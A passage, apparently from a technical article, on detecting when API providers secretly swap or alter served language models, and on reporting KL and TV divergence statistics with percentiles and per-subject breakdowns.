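Companies that serve models over the internet can replace or alter a model without telling their customers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes ways a provider might do this, such as using a quantised copy or sending only some requests to a cheaper model, and compares methods for detecting it.

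If a provider sends 10% of requests to another model, the TV distance between the served answers and the advertised model's answers is at most 0.1. A customer can hardly detect this from one answer, but about 30 of every 300 answers come from the other model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) detected this level of substitution with a few hundred requests by checking how likely the answers were under a local copy of the advertised model. The API charges came to cents. The audit also stayed within its false-alarm limit for all 26 ordinary honest services tested.

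Some services return log-probabilities along with the text, and these reveal much more than the sampled tokens do. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) used them to detect changes as small as a single step of fine-tuning. A change this small may have no practical effect, so a customer who detects one still has to check whether the answers got worse.

### Screening fine-tunes and reporting the results

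Developers also watch the KL divergence during training. According to Lambert, a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model. A moderate value is harder to interpret, because experiments have given conflicting results on how well KL on the new task predicts forgetting on other tasks. KL can help developers decide which versions to test first, but a low value on the training prompts does not justify skipping the tests.

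A published figure should come with its direction (if it is a KL divergence), the unit of text, the prompts, the sampling settings and the number of answers. A mean should also come with percentiles and means for each group of prompts, because it can hide a large change on a few prompts. Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 prompts and finds a TV of 0.01 on 970 of them and 0.68 on the other 30. The mean is 0.03 and the 95th percentile is 0.01, which both look harmless, but the 99th percentile is 0.68. If all 30 belong to a group of 50 chemistry prompts, the mean for chemistry is 0.41.

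To estimate such percentiles, the evaluator needs several answers per prompt, because with only one, the spread between prompts is partly due to chance. Even 20 answers leave a standard error of up to 0.11 in the TV for a single prompt. Results by subject also need large samples, because 100 prompts with one answer each give an error of up to 14 points at 95% confidence. A random sample can miss very rare prompts, so an evaluator worried about a particular subject should write prompts for it.

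Percentiles and results by subject help the evaluator find the answers that changed most, which a person or a benchmark can then check. But percentiles don't make KL a better guide to quality. In Nikolić and colleagues' tests, among versions that differed little from the original model, the 99th percentile of KL per token predicted benchmark scores hardly better than the mean did.
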